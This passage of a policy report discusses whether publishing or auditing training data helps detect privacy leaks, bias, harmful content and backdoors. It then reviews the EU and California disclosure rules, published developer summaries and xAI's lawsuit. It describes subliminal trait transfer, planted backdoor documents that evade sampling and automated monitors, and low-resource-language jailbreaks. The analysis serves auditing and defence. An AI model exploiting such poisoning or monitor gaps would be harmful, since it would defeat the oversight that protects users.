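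Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the two models' shared starting weights. When a student imitates a teacher that began with the same weights, training moves the student's weights in a similar direction to the teacher's, even if the text is about something else. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when both models come from the same original model.

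However, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that shared starting weights aren't necessary. They ran thousands of trials with small models and counted a trial as a success when the student became more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal than any student in a comparison group. When the teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of trials succeeded, and the typical increase in those trials was 35 percentage points. When one was a Pythia and the other an OLMo, 14% succeeded, with a typical increase of 2.5 points.

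Part of the signal was how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, which still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. By contrast, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal. Software might detect odd frequencies that a human reader would miss, if it had lists from an unbiased model for comparison.

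*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a method that recovers the teacher's trait from the data by searching for a prompt that would explain the data. The paper's own method identifies the trait from the change in the student's weights, without the data. For this kind of fault, access to the weights may therefore be more useful than a copy of the training data.

Subliminal learning matters for fully open models because their developers often train them on other models' output. According to Zingg and colleagues, much of the mathematics and code data used to post-train Nvidia's Nemotron 3 consists of answers written by language models. Publishing those answers doesn't reveal what the models that wrote them were trained on. Tang and colleagues found that two teacher models with similar preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own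 training documents expressed those preferences. They concluded that an auditor needs to examine the teacher's training data too.

Screening by software isn't reliable either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass an automated monitor and still make a small model misaligned.

### What openness costs

Publishing a corpus exposes the people in it. Anyone could search CommonPool's captions for a name, and a downloaded copy of a text corpus can preserve a page long after its owner has deleted it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace, which Ai2 built to help people understand its models, could also make personal details, copyrighted text and abuse in the corpus easier to find. Attackers can extract some records from a closed model too, but searching a published corpus takes seconds and finds every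 exact match.

Publishing a corpus also creates a legal risk for developers, because it proves that they used a particular book or somebody's personal details. Zingg and colleagues report that this risk has already led developers to publish less training data. Owners of valuable private data are unlikely to let a developer publish it, so a fully open model may have to do without some of the best material. Developers can instead train on that material without publishing it, as Nvidia does, but then outsiders can't search it.

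Attackers can also learn from a published corpus. Harmful answers are easier to get from models in languages that are rare in their training data, possibly because the models process those languages well enough to answer a request but not well enough to detect that it is harmful. An open corpus shows which languages those are. Publishing the filters helps people who want to plant text that will pass them, but it can also help defenders. Graf and colleagues were able to measure how much planted text gets through because the filters were public. Zingg and colleagues think attackers currently gain more from openness than defenders do, mainly because models are so hard to patch, and they consider public weights a greater help to attackers than public data. They also say that nobody has yet properly measured the added risk from each.

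### Access for vetted auditors

The winning teams in the auditing game didn't need the data to be public. A developer could show its corpus to a regulator or an outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement, which would avoid most of the exposure that publishing it would bring. Liu and colleagues note that OLMoTrace works for any model if the company running it has the full training data, so a closed developer could let auditors search the corpus on its own computers without giving them a copy.

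Zingg and colleagues accept that this may be enough for regulators, who could also make unannounced checks that a company is serving the model it submitted. But neither an auditor nor the public can confirm that the corpus on the developer's computers is the one that produced the weights. Fewer people would look for faults, and the public might trust an official approval more than the audit justified.

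Much also depends on the terms of the audit. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's account of its own risks on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions, but a less cooperative company could use such a right to hide a bad result. The reviewers expect different terms in future. An auditor of training data would at least need to choose the searches and be free to publish how many problems they found.

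### How much would access help with each fault?

Publishing the training data would help outsiders most with finding personal data. A search can establish whether an exact phone number is in the corpus, which membership inference can rarely do for a single record. It also shows the text before the number, which is usually the best prompt for testing whether the model memorised it. Testers would still have to run that test, because models don't memorise most of their training data. Publishing personal data also does the most harm to privacy, so a search service for auditors and for people looking for their own details seems better than a public download.

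**Demographic bias.** Testers can usually detect bias from a model's answers, so the data is more useful for explaining it. The pronoun experiments on Pythia and OLMo 2 needed the original corpus. Simple word counts are less reliable, as the OLMo 3 experiment showed. Outsiders would also need the post-training data and enough computing power to retrain at least a small model on an altered version of the data.

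**Harmful output.** If a developer says it filtered out dangerous biology, an auditor could search the pretraining corpus for what remains. The post-training data is probably a better guide to everyday behaviour and is far easier to examine. For OLMo 2 32B it contains 1.6 billion tokens, about one part in 2,900 of the total, so software could scan all of it for insecure code or bad medical advice, though it would miss some harmful examples.

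**Backdoors.** Access to the data would help least with backdoors, at least until someone knows what to look for. OLMo 2 32B trained on about 3.2 billion documents. If 250 of them were poisoned, an auditor who read a million at random would have about an 8% chance of finding at least one. The data becomes much more useful once someone has discovered a trigger phrase, perhaps with a scanner like Microsoft's. Investigators could then search the corpus for documents containing the phrase and look for others from the same source. But a developer that had planted the backdoor itself could have left those documents out of the published corpus.

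## What must developers disclose about training data, and what have they disclosed?

Two laws now require developers to describe their training data, but not to publish it: the European Union's AI Act, whose rules on this took effect in August 2025, and California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026. The summaries developers have published in response give outsiders some idea of where the data came from, but very little evidence about leaks, bias, harmful content or backdoors.

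### The European summary

Article 53 of the AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, adds that the summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed" and should take account of trade secrets. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form for the summary. The form covers every stage of training, including post-training, but not documents that a model looks up while answering.

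| Part of the form | What the developer must give |
|---|---|
| Developer and model | Names, contact details, release date, and any existing model that the developer modified |
| Overall data | Types of media, the size of each within one of three ranges, kinds of content, latest collection date, languages |
| Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones, a general description of the rest |
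| Licensed datasets | Whether there are any, and the types of media |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already public, otherwise a general description |
| Pages the developer crawled | The crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and a list of the main domain names |
| User data | Whether the developer used conversations with the model or data from its other products |
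| AI-generated data | Which models generated it |
| Other sources | A description, for example of scanned books or examples that paid staff wrote |
| Copyright opt-outs | How the developer respected them |
| Illegal content | A general description of how the developer avoided or removed it |

The thresholds let developers leave a lot out. A public dataset counts as large only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of that type the developer used. A developer with 13 trillion tokens of public text could therefore use the whole of The Pile, at 383 billion tokens, without naming it. The top size range for text is anything above 10 trillion tokens, and developers don't have to disclose the proportions in which they mixed their sources. The most specific requirement is the list of domain names, which must cover the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small companies need to list only the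 top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

The AI Act excuses free and open-source models from some requirements, but their developers must still describe the training data. If a company modifies someone else's model so much that it becomes legally responsible for the result, it has to describe only the data it added.

Developers must publish the summary by the time they release the model. Those that released a model before 2 August 2025, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-R1, have until 2 August 2027. They can leave gaps if they explain why the information is unavailable. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the office will not check the training data work by work.

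### California's twelve items

California requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets before they make a generative AI system available to Californians. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022. The text, which Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* reproduces, lists twelve items:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
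3. the number of data points, which can be a general range
4. the types of data points
5. whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning facts about groups of consumers with the identities removed
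9. whether and why the developer cleaned or changed the data
10. the period in which the developer collected it
11. when the developer first used it
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

California's AB 2013 exempts systems that only protect security and integrity, systems that only operate aircraft in US airspace, and systems built for national security or defence that are available only to a federal body. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law has no general exemption for small companies or open-weight models. The law also applies to anyone who substantially changes a system, including by fine-tuning. The definitions in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) count testing and validation as "training", so developers should arguably describe their test data too.

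California's training data transparency law sets no penalty of its own. Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026), in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, expect that the state could enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

California asks developers directly about personal information in their training data, whereas the European form mentions personal data only as an example of what a description might include. But California asks only whether the data contains any, and for a model trained on the open web the answer is almost certainly yes.

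### What the largest developers have published

The four best-known American developers have filled in the European form. The table below draws on OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family, and xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026).

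| Developer | Large public datasets | Main domains crawled | Filtering of personal information | Removal of illegal content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Common Crawl | Categories, such as research repositories and community sites | "Advanced" filtering to reduce it | Methods that "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and matching against known files |
| Anthropic | Common Crawl, plus unnamed datasets from sites such as GitHub | Categories, plus endings such as .com and .org | Not described | Filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking |
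| Google | None named | Sectors, such as education and law | Not described | Filtering that "may" cover pornography, violence and child abuse material |
| xAI | None named | Categories, nearly the same as OpenAI's | "Advanced" filtering to reduce it | Filtering, keyword rules and classifiers |

None of the four lists any domain names. OpenAI and xAI describe their languages in the same words, "strong English coverage and substantial representation across EU official languages", so a reader learns little about either company's data from the description.

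OpenAI ticks "no" when asked whether it trained on users' interactions with the model, then explains that it may train on ChatGPT conversations. It may be treating ChatGPT as a separate product from the model, but a ChatGPT user who read only the first answer would be misled. Google dates the first version of its summary to July 2026, although Gemini 3 Pro went on sale in the EU in November 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only a very brief description of the training data in the documentation Google published at launch.

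The California disclosures are even vaguer. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in a few short paragraphs. It gives 2018 as the approximate year the company began collecting data, whereas the European summary dates its crawled data from about March 2013, before OpenAI existed. The earlier date may refer to older archives that OpenAI acquired, but neither document explains the discrepancy. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's comparison, found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified specific datasets. Anthropic gave more context, including that personal information is "incidentally" present in its web data.

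In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston argues that Anthropic's California document doesn't meet even the law's minimum requirements. For the number of data points, Anthropic gave "billions of tokens", which Johnston considered far too low. Anthropic's later European summary supports this criticism, since it puts the text used for Claude Opus 5 at more than 10 trillion tokens. It also mentions "acquired physical texts", a source Johnston had noticed was missing from the California document. Johnston still thought Anthropic's disclosure might be the best of any leading company's.

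### Developers that disclose more

AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project at Trinity College Dublin, has found 80 European summaries and graded 64 of them for transparency and usefulness. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for Apertus is among the best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. The French company Pleias got A+ on both measures for its Baguettotron and Monad models. The summary for GPT-6 Astra got C+ and D+, Claude Opus 5's got C and D+, Gemini 3 Pro's got C+ and C, and Grok 4.5's got C and C. These grades reflect how detailed a summary is, so a high grade doesn't mean the data is clean. Apertus's developers also publish most of their corpus, so anyone who doubts the summary can search the data itself.

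AIAL also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it found none. Four are from IBM, which ranked first in the transparency index, so a missing summary doesn't prove that a developer is secretive. AIAL calls the list preliminary, and its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that some summaries were so hard to find that the researchers came across them by accident.

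By 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, AIAL had found no developer that named the websites it crawled. Most developers that used Common Crawl didn't name the version either. Common Crawl publishes new snapshots regularly, so without the version nobody can look up which pages a developer might have used. Enforcement may have had some effect since then. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary in August, and AIAL's list now includes DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. According to AIAL, the AI Office is investigating whether developers have complied, but AIAL doesn't mention any fines.

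### What can a reader learn from OpenAI's summary?

OpenAI published its training-data summary for GPT-6 Astra on 2 September 2026, the day before the model's release in the EU. Someone might read it to find out whether the model is likely to have problems with privacy, bias, harmful content or backdoors.

According to the summary, OpenAI used Common Crawl, so the raw data almost certainly contained personal details, and it may also have used ChatGPT conversations. The summary usefully links to the controls for opting out. But a promise to "reduce" personal information could mean removing almost any share of it. If unfiltered text contained genuine email addresses at the rate estimated for The Pile, 10 trillion tokens would include about 330 million. A filter that removed half would leave 165 million, and one that removed 99% would leave 3.3 million. (The true rate may be lower, because The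 Pile includes an archive of company emails.) OpenAI doesn't say which kinds of personal detail its filters look for or how many they miss.

There is even less information relevant to bias. The European form has a field for demographic features of the data, which developers need to fill in only where the information is readily available and relevant. OpenAI wrote there that the corpus "aims to provide broad topical, geographic, linguistic, and format coverage". A reader can't learn from this how much of the text is in African American English, or how often the pronouns near "engineer" are male. Post-training data greatly changed OLMo 3's gender bias, but OpenAI describes its own in a few general sentences about professionals who helped to create examples of office work.

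The only harmful content the form covers is material that is illegal under EU law. OpenAI writes only that its measures "may include" matching against known files, which is a sensible way to catch known abuse images, and it doesn't say how much it removed. Amazon's transparency report shows that a company can publish such a count without revealing its sources. OpenAI's summary refers to filtering for safety in general terms but has no other information about lawful but dangerous material, such as the biology papers in the filtering experiments.

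The form has no field for poisoning, and OpenAI doesn't mention it. A complete list of domains would help only a little, since an attacker could plant text on an obscure site outside the top 10% or in the comments of a famous one. The most useful clue is that OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of AI-generated data. Because of subliminal learning, an auditor would want to examine those models too. OpenAI also used internal and third-party models that it doesn't name.

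### How copyright shaped the rules

Many of these gaps make sense if the intended reader is a copyright owner. The EU recital uses copyright holders as its example of people who should be able to enforce their rights with the summary. The European Commission lists intellectual property first among the summary's purposes, though it also hopes the summary will help people exercise their data protection rights and help companies check how diverse a model's data is. California's law has more mixed origins. Two of its twelve items concern intellectual property and licensing, but the law firm Perkins Coie quotes a stated aim of helping people compare systems and address their shortcomings.

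A newspaper mainly wants to know whether a developer copied its site, which a list of domain names could show. Someone worried about safety needs to know how many personal details and how much dangerous biological information remained after filtering, how much text was in each dialect, and whether anyone looked for planted pages. Neither law requires developers to disclose any of this. Johnston similarly objects that AB 2013 requires developers to disclose when they first used their datasets but does not cover abuse images, information about biological weapons, or the questions used to test models.

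The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. But they don't have to include the results in the public summary, and the requirement doesn't apply to smaller models.

### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It made three constitutional claims. Forcing it to reveal trade secrets would take its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. Making it describe its data would be compelled speech, contrary to the First Amendment. And the law is too vague for a company to know what it must disclose.

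xAI's trade-secret claim is that disclosure would help its competitors. It wrote in its complaint that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). PPC Land reports that xAI also argued in the filing that if OpenAI learned xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it. California replied that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. On free speech, the state argued in its brief that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", facts that help consumers choose between products, as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

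That label matters because US courts are more willing to uphold rules about commercial speech. xAI wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly designed to serve it. On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal applied a less demanding test and refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but xAI had to show that it was likely to win. Bernal found that the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry made this difficult to conclude, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports.

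xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that one of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information ends. The court had published no decision as of 28 November. Its ruling will settle only whether to suspend the law against xAI for now, because the lower court has not yet decided the constitutional claims. Developers must comply in the meantime.

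xAI's European summary weakens its trade-secret claim. The company published it in July 2026, while the appeal was pending, and it covers much of the same ground without naming any dataset that a rival could copy. xAI also posted a short disclosure in California. If summaries this general satisfy the law, it is hard to see what secret they give away. xAI can answer that nobody knows whether they do, since California hasn't defined "high-level" and could later demand more. This seems to be the stronger part of its case, and it was close to Forrest's question.

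### Would more detail help?

Developers' worry about competition has some basis, because how a company chooses, cleans and mixes its data affects how good its model is. Goodwin compares this to a secret recipe. Copyright lawsuits give developers another reason to be vague. In December 2025, an OpenAI representative urged California lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data, according to *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025).

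These are better arguments for hiding sources than for hiding the results of safety checks. A rival would gain little from learning how many passports or abuse images a company's filters had caught. It is less clear whether companies should describe the filters precisely, since attackers could use the descriptions too.

Supporters of disclosure say that people cannot judge a model without basic facts about its data. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that a group of AI researchers made this argument to the appeals court and warned that secrecy can hide personal information and illegal material in the data. An article in Tech Policy Press compares xAI's lawsuit to food manufacturers' long resistance to nutrition labels. Nutrition labels give amounts, which the present summaries lack, and a label with only a promise of "steps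 to reduce salt" would be of little use to someone with high blood pressure.

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that longer lists of training data would make companies accountable. A list shows what a developer included but not why, and people need to know the reasons in order to contest the choice. For example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't explain how their crawlers decide which pages to collect first. Orr cites research showing that such decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Developers make many of these choices by trial and error, then write documentation that makes the choices seem orderly and never open to question.

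Orr's argument is most convincing for bias. If a filter removed most of the African American English from a corpus, a list of the remaining sources would not reveal it, but a record of how the developer chose and tested the filter might. The argument applies less well to leaks and poisoning, because nobody decided to include a particular person's home address or an attacker's planted page, so a record of reasons would not mention them. Developers can also easily invent reasons afterwards. If a company says it chose its filters to protect minority dialects, an outsider would still need the data, or a trustworthy auditor with access to it, to find out whether the filters did so.
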